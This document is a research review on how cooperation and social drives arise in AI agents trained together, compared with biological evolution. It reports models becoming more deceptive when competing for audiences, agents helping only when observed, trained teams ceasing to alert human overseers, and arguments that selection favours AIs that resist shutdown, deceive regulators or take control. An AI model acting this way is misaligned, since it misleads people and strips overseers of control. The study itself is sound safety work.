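Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds of a public goods game. In each round, each agent received 20 tokens and decided how many to put in a common pool, which grew by 60 percent and was split equally. If all seven shared a pool, an agent got back only 0.23 tokens for each token it contributed. Agents could also choose whether to join a group whose members could reward and punish one another.

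| Players | Average contribution, out of 20 | Free-riding |
|---|---|---|
| People, in an earlier experiment | 18.3 | Near 0% by the end |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% |
| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 11.1 | 0% |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 51% |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% |

The last three are reasoning models. The instructions did not give agents a goal, but o1-mini often treated its own payoff as the goal and explained that contributing nothing would maximise it. The non-reasoning models more often explained their choices by the good of the group.

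Average contributions from o3-mini rose from 9.3 to 12.6 tokens as its reasoning setting went from low to high, so the results don't show that more reasoning always makes a model more selfish. However, about 30 percent of o3-mini's choices at the high setting were free-riding, and that setting and o1-preview had only one run each.

van Erven (2025), in *[Re] Cooperate or Collapse*, found the opposite pattern in a game about sharing a natural resource, where models with reasoning training did better than general models of similar size. The different rules of the two games may explain this. In the resource game, an agent that overuses the resource reduces its own future income, so even a selfish agent has a reason to hold back if it plans ahead. In a public goods game, an agent loses most of each token it contributes unless its contribution persuades others to contribute too.

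*Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026) tested three more recent reasoning models, Claude 4.6 Sonnet, Gemini 3 and GPT 5.2, and found that they gave more weight to a partner's strategy than non-reasoning models did. They always cooperated when cooperation was in each player's own interest. Their behaviour differed in the last round, when a partner can no longer return a favour.

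Language models also seem to lack some of the human emotions behind punishment. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) found that the option to punish lowered simulated agents' final contributions by 0.25 to 2.32 tokens, whereas it raised contributions by about 12 tokens in the human experiment used for comparison. Agents that had just been punished were no more likely to punish others in the next round, so they showed little sign of wanting revenge. Piedrahita and colleagues likewise found that every model rewarded more often than it punished, while people punished more often than they rewarded.

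### Training that removes cooperation, and a method that restores it

Reinforcement learning changes a model's weights, so its effects can last after the game. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) trained models from several families. Each model played against itself and was rewarded for its own points. In the prisoner's dilemma, all of them cooperated to some extent at first and became greedier during training. Every model trained this way ended up greedy in all three games the team tested.

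One of these games, Trust-and-Split, requires conversation. Two players divide ten coins, which are worth 10 points each to the player with the winning rock-paper-scissors hand and 1 point each to the other. Each player knows only its own hand. The players exchange messages and then say how many coins they want. If their requests total more than ten, the program divides the coins in proportion to the requests.

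The players do best over many rounds if they tell the truth and give all the coins to whoever values them more. That produces 100 points per round, or an average of 50 each as the hands change. If both always ask for everything, they get five coins each, worth an average of 27.5 points per player. Ordinary training led to this second outcome. The agents still told each other their hands honestly, but they no longer used this information to cooperate, and both asked for all the coins.

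The team's remedy was Advantage Alignment, a simpler relative of LOLA that does not need to look inside the partner's network. An advantage is how much better a move turns out than usual. Leaving out the discounting of time, the method reinforces each move in proportion to

own advantage + β × partner's advantage × sum of own recent advantages

where β sets the strength of the second part. Suppose a favour costs the agent 1 point and gives the partner 3, and β is 0.5. If the agent's recent advantages add up to 2, the result is −1 + 0.5 × 3 × 2 = 2, so training encourages the favour. If they add up to −2, the result is −4, and training discourages it. The rule resembles gratitude and resentment, but it operates only during training. The finished model does not need to know its partner's points.

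The table shows average points per round in Trust-and-Split for a small model, Qwen 2.5 7B, after three kinds of training.

| Training | Paired with itself | Paired with a greedy agent | What the greedy agent earned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own points | 27.5 | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Both players' points added together | 49.9 | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 26.2 | 30.0 |

Agents trained to maximize the players' combined points were the best partners but also the easiest to exploit. Advantage Alignment agents gained somewhat less from cooperation but were harder to exploit. A new selfish agent trained against a fixed Advantage Alignment agent learned to cooperate, because cooperating earned it the most points.

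A small, selfish agent playing with GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model that the researchers ran with little reasoning, learned to misstate which hand had won and persuade the larger model to ask for fewer coins. A habitually cooperative model can therefore make deception profitable for others.

Even with the remedy, two of the eight training runs produced greedy agents, and all three attempts with another model, Olmo 3, broke down into malformed text. Training without the reciprocal part of the rule always produced greedy agents, even when they practised against past versions of themselves. Weis and colleagues did get cooperation from ordinary learning rules, but their agents trained with a variety of unfamiliar agents and had to work out during the game how each one behaved.

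### Competing for an audience

In Trust-and-Split, each player sees the other's hand and request after every round, so a partner can respond to a lie. But customers and voters often can't check what they hear. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, to win over such an audience by writing sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts about news stories.

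For each item, a model wrote two messages, and 20 simulated people each commented on them and chose one. The researchers then trained the model on the more popular message. In a second version, shown in the table, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments. Another language model checked the messages for false or misleading claims.

| Task | Model | Contests won against the untrained version | Deceptive messages before training | After training |
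|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Deception increased in five of the six cases, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. One trained model described a watch case as silicone when the product description did not mention the material. Most messages remained honest, and some of the large relative increases started from very low rates. Qwen's disinformation on social media nearly tripled, for example, but still appeared in fewer than one post in 20.

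Although nobody rewarded the models for lying, training probably made misleading messages more common because the few that appeared tended to win. The Price equation explains the spread of any trait in the same way. The audience saw only the messages and never dealt with the same seller again, so the models faced no penalty for lying. Llama's social media posts became both more popular and more accurate, so competition for attention does not always favour deception.

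The gains also held with real people. In 925 comparisons, people picked the product description that would make them more likely to buy, and they chose the trained Llama model's version 56 percent of the time.

### Teams with a shared reward

AI companies are now training language models to work in teams, usually with a common goal. *Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the most detailed examples, from the company General Reasoning. A single 120-billion-parameter model plays a chief executive and up to eight specialists, who share files and talk on a message board. The team trains on 147 kinds of task, such as writing software and managing investments. Each agent gets the same credit, based on the team's total reward, regardless of its own contribution.

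The agents share their weights and reward, so they have the same incentives as clones under kin selection. Over 200 training steps, the proportion of teams in which a specialist planned or offered to help a teammate rose from 10 percent to nearly 60 percent. Teams also checked one another's work more often.

Zarov and colleagues then tested versions of the model saved during training in games it had not been trained on, and the helpfulness did not carry over reliably. In a public goods game without punishment, agents contributed 49 percent of their tokens at step 50, 81 percent at step 100, 31 percent at step 150 and 51 percent at step 200. They usually began generously, but in 71 percent of the games from step 150 onwards, nobody contributed in the final round. When players could punish each other, contributions stayed between 94 and 97 percent throughout training. This differs from the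 result for the agents that contributed slightly less under the threat of punishment, so the effect of sanctions evidently depends on the model or the details of the game.

Trust declined more steadily in a stag hunt, where eight agents each chose between a guaranteed 4 tokens and a larger prize that required at least six of them to cooperate. The share who tried for the larger prize fell from 98 to 56 percent. The agents wrote more often about the safety of the guaranteed payoff and their doubts about what the others would do, but their written reasoning did not become more openly selfish.

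Hostility declined during training too. In a game between two teams, agents at step 50 spent 56 percent of their tokens on harming the other side. This fell to about 2 percent, then rose to between 10 and 12 percent by the end. But agents mostly kept the tokens they saved or gave them to their own team, and never put more than 1 percent into a fund that would benefit everyone.

These changes fit an agent that has become better at judging what each situation rewards. Contributions continued where other players could punish free-riders, but collapsed towards the end of games where nobody could. Højmark and colleagues found a related pattern in o3: whether it kept its promises depended on what it thought its grader wanted. However, Zarov and colleagues did not train a comparable model to work alone, so the shared reward may not have caused the changes.

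Training also changed how often the agents reported problems to the people overseeing them. In one scenario, other agents pressed them to join a cyberattack to get credit for an impossible task. They refused at every stage of training, but the share of runs in which any agent alerted the human evaluators fell from 77 percent to zero. Reporting also fell in a scenario about taking control from a human committee. In a scenario about an unsafe product, it fell and then largely recovered. Zarov and colleagues suggest that the agents stopped reporting because training never rewarded them for contacting anyone outside the team.

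Other companies' methods differ mainly in how they assign credit among agents. According to Zarov and colleagues, Kimi K2.5's developers trained only the agent that coordinates the others, because it was hard to tell which helpers deserved credit. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's training added a bonus for collaboration to the team's reward. One of the largest teams, a group of about 10,000 agents working at once, produced OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow.

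Agents in such teams have little reason to exploit one another, so this training can teach them to divide work and share information without teaching them how to treat someone whose interests conflict with theirs. The Trust-and-Split agents that trained on both players' points also lacked experience with conflicting interests. They cooperated almost perfectly with each other but lost heavily to the first greedy partner they met.

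## How training differs from biological evolution

AI companies train teams of language models under conditions very different from those in which human drives evolved. Most of the differences make lasting social drives less likely to appear. A designer could remove several of these differences, but doing so would usually be expensive or have unwelcome side effects.

### Fitness is a score that someone chose

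Artificial agents can often raise the score that designers choose for them without doing what the designers wanted, whereas an animal can't have surviving descendants merely by appearing to have them. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) illustrates this problem with the example of a dog in Paris that received a steak in 1908 for pulling a drowning child from the Seine. The dog was pushing children into the river and receiving more steaks for rescuing them until people realised what it was doing.

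Because designers choose the training score, they can select for kindness directly, which natural selection never did. But they can select only for kindness that their tests detect. Suppose an agent meets ten others who need help, loses 1 point each time it helps, and is observed by the designers in two of the meetings. An agent that always helps loses 10 points. An agent that can tell when it is being observed, and helps only then, loses 2 points and looks equally kind. If the training score also counts these points, as it probably would because designers want capable agents, selection favours the second agent.

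Designers can avoid this by giving up the score and letting agents multiply when they find enough food, as the foraging parents did, but they lose control over which drives evolve. Male lions, for example, often kill cubs fathered by other males, because a lioness without young cubs is more ready to mate. According to Hendrycks, these killings account for about a quarter of cub deaths, and a gene for kindness to all cubs would soon disappear.

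### Copies keep what they have learned

Most of what an animal learns is lost when it dies. Its offspring inherit only genes, which hold limited information. *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020), which estimates how much computing advanced AI would need, gives figures of about 750 million bytes for the human genome and at least 100 trillion connections between neurons for the brain. That is about one byte for every 130,000 connections, so genes can't record an adult's habits one connection at a time. They can make company pleasant, and each child then learns its own ways of getting it.

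Training has no such bottleneck, since a program can copy all of a network's weights, including everything the network has learned. Wang and colleagues did this when they replaced weak agents with copies of strong ones. If the copies inherit a helpful policy intact, they gain little from a drive that would help them relearn it, so helpfulness can remain a habit without such a drive.

Learning is also much faster than selection. In *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*, Pope assumes that a brain updates itself twice a second, which he considers conservative. That comes to about 1.3 billion updates in 20 years, while genes change only from one generation to the next. People do pass on some of what they learn through culture, so the contrast with artificial agents is a matter of degree.

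A designer could restore the bottleneck by giving every new agent an untrained policy and letting it inherit only a reward function. A reward function would then spread only if it helped agents that start untrained. Ackley and Littman's 1991 agents worked somewhat like this, since they inherited starting connections but not what their parents had learned. The disadvantage is that this takes more training, because every agent has to learn everything from scratch.

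Developers also copy one another. Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, point out that AI improvements spread sideways between lineages, as genes do among bacteria, whereas most animals inherit almost entirely from their parents. If every group adopts the same successful weights, the groups become alike, and selection between them has no differences to act on. An experimenter can prevent this by keeping the lineages separate, but that is hard to do in an industry where companies imitate their competitors.

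### Agents seldom die or depend on one another

A vampire bat that fails to find blood one night may starve, and other members of its group keep it alive by regurgitating blood for it. Agents in Cleanup or Harvest never face such an emergency. They lose points in a bad game but start the next one unharmed. They therefore have little use for friends who help even when repayment is unlikely, though Tooby and Cosmides consider such help central to human friendship. The agents also have no offspring, so nothing favours the parental bond from which other mammalian attachments probably developed.

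Designers can add hunger, death and helpless offspring, as the simulation of foraging parents did on a small scale. But mortality favours other traits besides care, and an environment harsh enough to make agents need one another could also make them dangerous. Boudry and Friederich discuss a thought experiment by the computer scientist Pedro Domingos, in which millions of robots fight inside a walled jungle for control of the factory that builds them. They agree that agents from such a contest would probably seek dominance and resist being switched off.

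### Small populations and few generations

Wang and colleagues evolved reward networks in a population of 50, and Waibel and colleagues ran 1,600 robots for 500 generations. By comparison, our ancestors have lived through roughly a quarter of a million generations since splitting from the ancestors of chimpanzees.

Chance has more influence in a small population. As a rule of thumb, selection can reliably spread a variant only if its advantage is well above 1/N, where N is the number of breeding individuals. The threshold is 2 percent among 50 agents and 0.01 percent among 10,000. Small advantages also take a long time to spread. A variant with advantage s needs about

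2 ln(N) / s generations

to go from a single copy to nearly the whole population. With N = 10,000, that is about 1,800 generations for an advantage of 1 percent and 180 for an advantage of 10 percent.

Designers can compensate for small populations in ways that natural selection could not. They can average each agent's score over many games, so that luck matters less, or make mutations larger. Cotra mentions smaller populations and less noisy measures of fitness as fairly simple ways to improve on evolution. A small population is therefore not a serious obstacle to evolving a simple drive, such as one stored in a reward network of 14 numbers. It is a greater obstacle to evolving something like guilt, which requires an agent to notice that someone is hurt, remember having caused it, find this unpleasant and know how to make amends. If each of these abilities is only slightly useful without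 the others, a small population may lose them by chance before any agent has them all.

### Bodies and childhood

Human social drives rely heavily on the body. Skin contact, crying and smiling take much the same form in every generation, so they give inborn drives reliable triggers, which are otherwise hard to provide. Most artificial agents have no equivalent signals, although a designer could add some that are hard to fake.

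Childhood may matter even more. In *Mothers and Others* (2009), the anthropologist Sarah Blaffer Hrdy argues that our ancestors became unusually attentive to one another because they raised children together. Other great ape mothers rarely let anyone else hold a newborn. Among hunter-gatherers, fathers, grandmothers, older children and unrelated neighbours help with babies. A child needs about 13 million calories before it can feed itself, more than its mother could supply alone. Hrdy reasons that babies who were good at reading people and winning them over received more care and survived more often. If she is right, the drive to be liked began as a way for infants to stay alive.

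Comparisons between primates support part of this account. In 2014, Judith Burkart and colleagues tested 15 species, including humans, with a device that let one animal deliver food to its groupmates while getting none itself. The amount of infant care provided by helpers other than the mother predicted this generosity better than any other factor they examined. Marmosets, small monkeys whose whole family carries and feeds the young, were among the generous species. But they have not developed anything like human morality, so shared child care can't be sufficient to produce it.

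The foraging parents are the closest simulated counterpart, but those agents did not learn during their lives, so their infancy was only a period of vulnerability. A closer test would give infants several possible carers who could refuse to help, and let the infants learn how to attract care. Existing methods could probably run this test in a simple world. Language models also lack a childhood, although they learn from text written by people who had one.

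### The cost of simulating evolution

To estimate how much computation evolution performed, Cotra counted the activity of nervous systems in FLOPs. A FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on a computer.

1. Animals with neurons have existed for about 10¹⁶ seconds, or several hundred million years.
2. At a typical moment, about 10²¹ animals were alive, most of them with nervous systems about as simple as a tiny worm's.
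3. Each nervous system performed the equivalent of about 10⁴ FLOP per second, which gives 10²⁵ per second for all of them.
4. Multiplying 10²⁵ by 10¹⁶ gives 10⁴¹ FLOP.

xAI's Grok 4 had the largest known training run listed by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Cotra's estimate for evolution is 200 trillion times larger. Many models released in 2026 used less computing than Grok 4. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) relays Anthropic's statement that most of its Claude models that year used no more than 10²⁶ FLOP, although a reply notes that the largest may have used more. Epoch AI finds that the computing used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, closing the gap from Grok 4 would take about 20 years, if there were enough chips, electricity and money.

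The estimate is very rough. It leaves out bodies and the surrounding world, which a simulation would also have to provide in some form. But it also includes nematodes, which a simulation built to study friendship would not need. They account for much of the total. By Cotra's figures, the world's nematodes perform slightly more computation than all living people.

Starting later in evolution would take much less computation. If designers already had a simulated ape and ran 100,000 brains at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second each for the last six million years of human evolution, the brains would need about 2 × 10³⁴ FLOP, or 40 million times the computation used to train Grok 4. That is still far out of reach, and nobody has a simulated ape.

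### Simulating only what matters for values

In *Can we simulate human evolution to create a somewhat aligned AGI?* (2022), Thomas Kwa suggests finding the features of human evolution that were necessary for our values and simulating only those. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of what people can.) These features might include pair bonds, brains whose structure depends on genes, and the ability to learn what others are thinking by questioning them. Kwa starts from the view that aligning AI may prove too difficult because nobody knows how to put human values into a machine, whereas evolution has produced those values at least once.

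Designers would build these features into a series of training environments. Kwa thought fewer than 100 features might be enough. As the simulated beings approached human ability, the designers would breed them for cooperation and concern for a wide range of others. If alignment still looked hopeless, the beings would go on to become superintelligent, leave the simulation and take control of Earth before a worse AI could. Kwa hoped the result might be at least half as good as a future guided by what people would want if they were wiser and better informed.

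A common objection is that human values are fragile, so a future with everything we value except novelty, for example, might be nearly worthless. Kwa replied that the process that produces values may be robust even if the values themselves are fragile. Omitting one value can ruin a list of values, but a species with a slightly different history might still develop values much like ours. He also recognised that human values might depend on countless accidents that nobody could identify, in which case the plan would fail.

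Kwa put the chance that this was a good idea at less than 20 percent, and one of his main doubts was how much computing it would need. A simulation could skip 20-year childhoods and leave out bodies that weigh 50 times as much as the brain. He expected such savings to reduce the computing needed by several orders of magnitude, but still not enough to make the plan competitive. He thought developers might use it if it took 3 times as much computing as ordinary training, but might not if it took 1,000 times as much.

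If, as Hrdy argues, human sympathy evolved because children were helpless for years, then skipping childhood would remove one of the features that mattered most. One reader of Kwa's post objected more generally that if designers replaced the genes, bodies, memories and ancestral environment with something simpler, they would just be training a network to do things that seem nice and hoping for the best.

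Steven Byrnes replied that the cost probably made the plan irrelevant, because developers using cheaper methods would build powerful AI first. He also thought the plan would succeed only by a very low standard, such as producing beings no worse than a hot-tempered psychopath who grew up on an alien planet. If that standard were good enough, he was fairly optimistic about meeting it without evolution. Competition might also continue after the beings left the simulation, favouring those that discarded their social instincts.

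### Designing learning algorithms instead of evolving them

Byrnes has a broader reason to doubt that evolution will be repeated in computers. People often compare training with evolution, since both are slow outer processes that produce a clever inner one. Byrnes, in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, prefers a different comparison:

| In people | In AI |
|---|---|
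| Genome | The code that engineers write |
| Learning during life | Training |
| An adult's thoughts and actions | What the trained agent does |

This table has no row for evolution because engineers do the design work that evolution did in animals. The Wright brothers studied soaring birds but did not breed generations of flying machines, and engineers likewise invented the major learning algorithms themselves.

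Byrnes argued that automated search is best at finding programs that need little computing power but are too complicated for people to write, such as one that recognises trucks in photographs. Learning algorithms rest on a few general principles, so people can write them, but a single run can occupy a supercomputer for weeks. A search that had to try millions of them would need an infeasible amount of computing. Language models are a partial exception, because their training has produced some ability to learn within a conversation. Byrnes acknowledged this but doubted that it would be enough for AGI.

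If he is right, the usual path of AI development will not produce social drives. He expects engineers to copy the brain's general method of learning, ignore the part of the brain that calculates rewards, and begin with whatever reward function is easiest to write.

His argument is weaker against evolving only the reward function. He accepts that developers will use automated search to adjust settings in algorithms they have designed, which is close to what Wang and colleagues did. A full set of social drives may also be complicated enough to make a search attractive. But testing each candidate requires training an agent from start to finish, so the search would still take a lot of computation.

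### How repeatable human sociality is

If similar conditions have often produced similar behaviour in unrelated species, recreating those conditions in training is more likely to work. There is good evidence of this pattern for kin altruism. Worker castes that give up most or all of their own reproduction evolved separately in several groups of bees, wasps and ants. In 2008, William Hughes and colleagues examined eight such lineages and found that the ancestral females in each had mated with a single male. A worker in such a family is on average as closely related to her siblings as to her own offspring, which is the condition under which Hamilton's rule most easily favours helping to raise siblings. Some bacteria that live in chains also sacrifice about one cell in ten to supply the others with nitrogen.

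But similar behaviour doesn't have to come from similar drives. Nobody thinks these bacteria feel affection, and Hendrycks makes the same point about insects. Elephants and dolphins seem more like us, but they share our mammalian bonding system. So there is much stronger evidence that helping evolves repeatedly than that anything like sympathy does.

Human-style cooperation looks much harder to repeat. People follow common rules in groups of thousands of non-relatives and punish strangers who break them. As far as anyone knows, this has evolved only once in more than half a billion years of animal life. Many other species live in stable groups, recognise individuals and raise their young for years, but have not evolved it.

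We can infer little about the odds from the fact that natural selection produced our social instincts. Only a species with something like our abilities could ask the question, so we would see one success whether the chance was one in ten or one in a billion. The starting point probably matters a great deal. Another reader of Kwa's post suggested that evolution rerun from chimpanzees might well produce values fairly similar to ours, but that evolution rerun from the first self-copying molecules probably would not. Simple artificial agents are much closer to the molecules as a starting point.

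### Whether selection would make AI selfish

Natural selection may also act on AI systems without any designer intending it. Hendrycks argues that it occurs whenever individuals differ, later versions resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread more than others. AI systems meet all three conditions, because companies build many of them, base new ones on old ones, and drop those that do badly.

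Hendrycks expects this competition to favour selfish systems, whose behaviour spreads their designs at others' expense, intentionally or not. A system that has made itself hard to switch off will outlast one that is easy to replace. A system that only appears useful may sell as well as one that is useful. A company willing to deceive regulators has an advantage over an honest competitor if it doesn't get caught, and a company whose AI will deceive regulators on its behalf may have the same advantage.

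Boudry and Friederich reply that the three conditions don't determine which traits will spread. Dog breeding meets them all, yet many breeds are gentle and obedient because people stopped aggressive dogs from reproducing. The outcome depends on who controls reproduction. GPT-5 exists because people decided to build it, not because GPT-4 made varied copies of itself that competed to succeed it. Boudry and Friederich therefore describe present AI as domesticated, but they stress that domesticated AI isn't necessarily safe, since people also breed fighting dogs and armies may want lethal machines.

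They also deny that commercial competition always makes technology more dangerous. Flying became safer while airlines competed, because passengers, regulators and courts punished companies for accidents. The bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie in 1988 exposed security failures that helped bankrupt the airline. They acknowledge that AI is harder to regulate this way, because it has many more uses and ways to fail, and its designers understand its workings less well.

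Hendrycks had anticipated part of this reply, arguing that people who choose among AI systems are under competitive pressure, so they may choose the system that keeps them in business over the one they consider safest. A system that understands the selection process could also hide its selfishness. Boudry and Friederich answer that a system would hide its selfishness only if it was already selfish, so the argument is partly circular.

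That answer has become less reassuring. Competing for an audience usually made El and Zou's models more deceptive, although nobody rewarded them for lying. Training also made o3 keep its promises less reliably when it predicted that its grader would disregard whether it kept them. Both cases show that choosing systems for what they appear to do can produce traits that nobody would have chosen, although Boudry and Friederich might reply that neither case involves natural selection over many generations. These failures can also be harder to notice than a plane crash, because a customer may never learn that a sales pitch was false.

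The two sides do agree that if AI systems began copying themselves without human supervision, like domestic animals gone feral, competition could favour selfishness in the way Hendrycks fears.

### Foxes bred for tameness

A Siberian experiment shows how quickly breeders can change a social drive when they can see the trait they want. In 1959, the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began breeding silver foxes for tameness, starting with 30 males and 100 females from fur farms. His colleague Lyudmila Trut, who later ran the project, described the results in 1999. Experimenters offered each young fox food while trying to stroke it, and usually let only the tamest 4 or 5 percent of males and 20 percent of females breed. They did not train the foxes and limited their contact with people, so that any tameness would be inherited.

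By the sixth generation, some pups whimpered for attention and licked the experimenters as dogs do. This friendliest class made up 18 percent of pups in the tenth generation, 35 percent in the twentieth, and 70 to 80 percent after 40 years and about 45,000 foxes. These foxes sought human company without having learned that it would benefit them, which is much closer to a social drive than to a habit.

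The selection was modest. Choosing one male in 20 and one female in 5 is equivalent to halving the candidates between three and four times per generation, or about 66 times over 20 generations. Kwa's plan assumed thousands of halvings, roughly the number he thought it had taken to turn wolves into dogs.

Critics have questioned how much the experiment shows about domestication. Kathryn Lord and colleagues pointed out in 2020 that the foxes descended from animals bred on Canadian fur farms since the late nineteenth century. Breeders there had already produced fairly tame foxes, some with the spotted coats that people later attributed to Belyaev's selection. Trut and colleagues disputed the comparison. The criticism mainly concerns the popular claim that selecting for tameness also produces floppy ears, spots and other features of domestic animals. Lord and colleagues accepted that the foxes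 had become tamer, but the foxes' history suggests that they were already partly tame when Belyaev began.

Belyaev had another advantage that designers of artificial agents lack. Fox pups already seek warmth, food and company from their mothers, and even unselected pups explore for a few weeks before they become fearful. According to Trut, fear appeared at about six weeks in ordinary pups and at nine weeks or later in tame ones, which gave the tame pups longer to form attachments. Selection could therefore extend and redirect existing drives. The test was also hard for a fox to cheat, because the fox didn't know that its chance to breed depended on approaching the experimenter's hand.

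## Whether drives formed among AI agents would extend to humans

Belyaev bred his foxes to be friendly to people, but most artificial agents train only with one another. Whether any concern they develop would extend to people depends partly on what triggers it.

### Byrnes and Cannell on what would trigger the drives

Steven Byrnes expects that agents of roughly equal power that live together and gain from cooperation would develop social instincts, though perhaps not human ones. Their reward functions would need a way to detect when another agent is nearby, which he expects to be a messy set of crude cues, like the innate face detector in people. If developers used the same reward function to train a new AI around humans, the AI might treat people as members of its group, as outsiders, or as things to which its social instincts don't apply. Byrnes thinks nobody can predict which. Human social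 instincts are just as inconsistent toward animals, sometimes shaping how we treat them but having little influence on how factory farms are run.

Jacob Cannell finds it hard to imagine an agent that cares about simulated people but not real ones. Such an agent would need a strangely specific detector to tell them apart, and it would have to be sure that our world was not another simulation. He thinks innate detectors mattered more to our small-brained ancestors than they would to an advanced AI, which would learn what a mind is by living among minds. People readily see minds in animals and even in objects, so he expects an agent raised among realistic simulated humans to recognize minds in real humans too.

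A 1944 experiment supports him on that point. The psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed 34 students a short film of two triangles and a circle moving around a box, and all but one described the shapes as living beings with intentions.

But an agent could recognise that humans have minds without caring about them, as a swindler does. Cannell's argument works only if the drive is attached to the agent's learned concept of another mind, rather than to a cue that happened to accompany it in training. He concedes that this connection is probably more fragile than general curiosity and may be hard to preserve as agents become more capable. His argument also assumes realistic humans in the training world, whereas the co-players in games like Gathering are coloured squares.

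### Raising agents in a simulated world

*LOVE in a simbox is all you need* (Cannell, 2022) describes a way to train and test such agents. LOVE stands for "learning others' values or empowerment", where empowerment means being able to achieve whatever one may come to want. A simbox is a simulation sealed off from the outside world. Kwa hoped to breed agents with good values, but Cannell proposes that engineers design the agents and use simulations to find out which designs work.

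The earliest simboxes could be text adventures run by a language model. Later ones would resemble Minecraft, and eventually realistic fantasy worlds where small societies of agents grow up, cooperate and compete to survive. Magic would replace technology. Agents would have practical reasons to master it, so it would test their inventiveness, and spells could stand in for dangerous technologies such as nuclear weapons.

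Each agent would start out selfish, driven by curiosity and a desire to control its own future. As it learned to predict others, it would form an idea of what they wanted, and its design would gradually connect that idea to its own reward. Cannell therefore expects young agents to score badly on altruism and would not reject a design for that reason.

The agents would spend their whole lives in the simulation and have no concept of a computer, so they would probably not suspect that anyone was testing them. Cannell also wants to avoid religions that promise judgement after death, because an agent that expects to be judged has a selfish reason to be kind. OpenAI's o3 had a similar reason to keep its promises when it believed its grader rewarded honesty.

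Cannell proposes three ways to measure altruism:

1. Designers arrange situations in which an agent's choice matters a great deal to others, and panels of people score what it does. The judges can inspect the agent's thoughts, and the agent never learns its score.
2. In the most promising designs, one agent eventually wins enough magical power to decide everyone's fate. It can bring all the others back to life and empower them permanently, but only by sacrificing itself, or it can rule forever at their expense.
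3. The designers copy the other agents, living and dead, out of several finished worlds and let them choose which winner's world they would like to live in.

The second test is a good test of a social drive because the others can no longer reward or punish the winner. The first is weaker than it looks because, although the agents don't receive the scores, the engineers do, and they will keep the designs that score well. Over many rounds, this could favour designs that merely look altruistic to the judges.

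In *My take on Jacob Cannell's take on AGI safety*, Byrnes calls simbox testing an excellent idea and wants people to start preparing for it now, but he would use it mainly as an extra check on a design people already have strong reasons to trust. He worries that because a simbox differs from reality, the same training method could produce kind agents in one and unkind agents in the other. Keeping agents ignorant of computers makes them easier to contain but also makes the simbox less like reality.

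Cannell replies that people born 2,000 years apart also grew up with very different knowledge, yet differed little in their capacity to care about others. Cannell argues that a good design should be at least as robust, and that designers could include rough equivalents of modern ideas if necessary. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because people in both periods lived among other humans. An agent that left a simbox would discover that it had only ever cared about programs like itself, and that it was now dealing with humans.

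### Why the pressures may not cover people

Even if a drive could respond to people, selection might not favour one that did. Kin selection would not protect people, because a person carries no copies of an agent's weights or reward settings. Relatedness is therefore zero, and rb can never exceed c.

Reciprocity protects people only while they can help or harm AI systems in return. People can do both today because they supply the chips and electricity and decide which models to copy. That could change if AI systems ran most of the economy and could get nearly everything they needed from one another.

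Suppose an agent gives up c = 1 point to help a person, who can return only b = 0.5. Repetition makes helping worthwhile only when the chance of another round, w, is greater than c/b. Here c/b is 2, and a probability can't be greater than 1, so repetition can't make helping worthwhile. The agent loses half a point each round, which adds up to 5 points over ten rounds and 50 over a hundred.

The power to do harm can make up for having little to offer. Suppose the person helps in the first round, and then takes h points from the agent in every later round if the agent has refused to help. An agent that always helps expects (b − c)/(1 − w) over the whole relationship, and one that never helps expects b − hw/(1 − w). Helping is better when

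w > c/(b + h).

If h = 1, the threshold falls from 2 to 2/3. At w = 0.9, the agent expects to lose 5 points by helping and 8.5 by refusing, so it helps.

But the agent would be better off with no relationship at all. Cooperation that depends on people's power to punish therefore gives the agent a reason to reduce that power, for example by making itself harder to switch off. Once h falls to 0.5, the threshold reaches 1, and helping is not worthwhile in any relationship that might end.

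Reputation might protect people who had no power. If agents refused to deal with any agent that had mistreated a human, even a selfish agent would treat humans well. The agents would need some reason to enforce such a rule, but the rule itself would not have to benefit them. Köster and colleagues' agents enforced a useless taboo because they earned points for punishing offenders. The protection would last only as long as the agents found the rule worth enforcing.

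### Kindness within groups and hostility between them

Competition between groups could make matters worse for people. In *The Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War* (2007), the economists Jung-Kyoo Choi and Samuel Bowles simulated small groups like those of prehistoric hunter-gatherers. Each individual inherited one trait that determined whether it made sacrifices to help its group, and another that determined whether it was hostile or tolerant toward outsiders.

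| | Hostile to outsiders | Tolerant of outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| **Altruist** | Helps the group and fights for it | Helps the group and trades with outsiders |
| **Not an altruist** | Makes conflict likelier but doesn't fight | Trades with outsiders and gives the group nothing |

Hostile individuals missed the gains from trade. Altruists put themselves at a disadvantage by helping others, and those who were also hostile risked dying in battle. When two groups fought, the one with more fighters tended to win, and the winners' descendants took over the losers' territory.

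Neither trait could have spread alone. Altruists did worse than selfish members of their own group, and hostile individuals did worse than traders. But the two traits could evolve together, because hostility caused wars and groups with many hostile altruists won them. The simulated populations spent most of their time in one of two states. In one, most individuals were hostile altruists and wars were frequent. In the other, most were tolerant and selfish, and groups were usually at peace.

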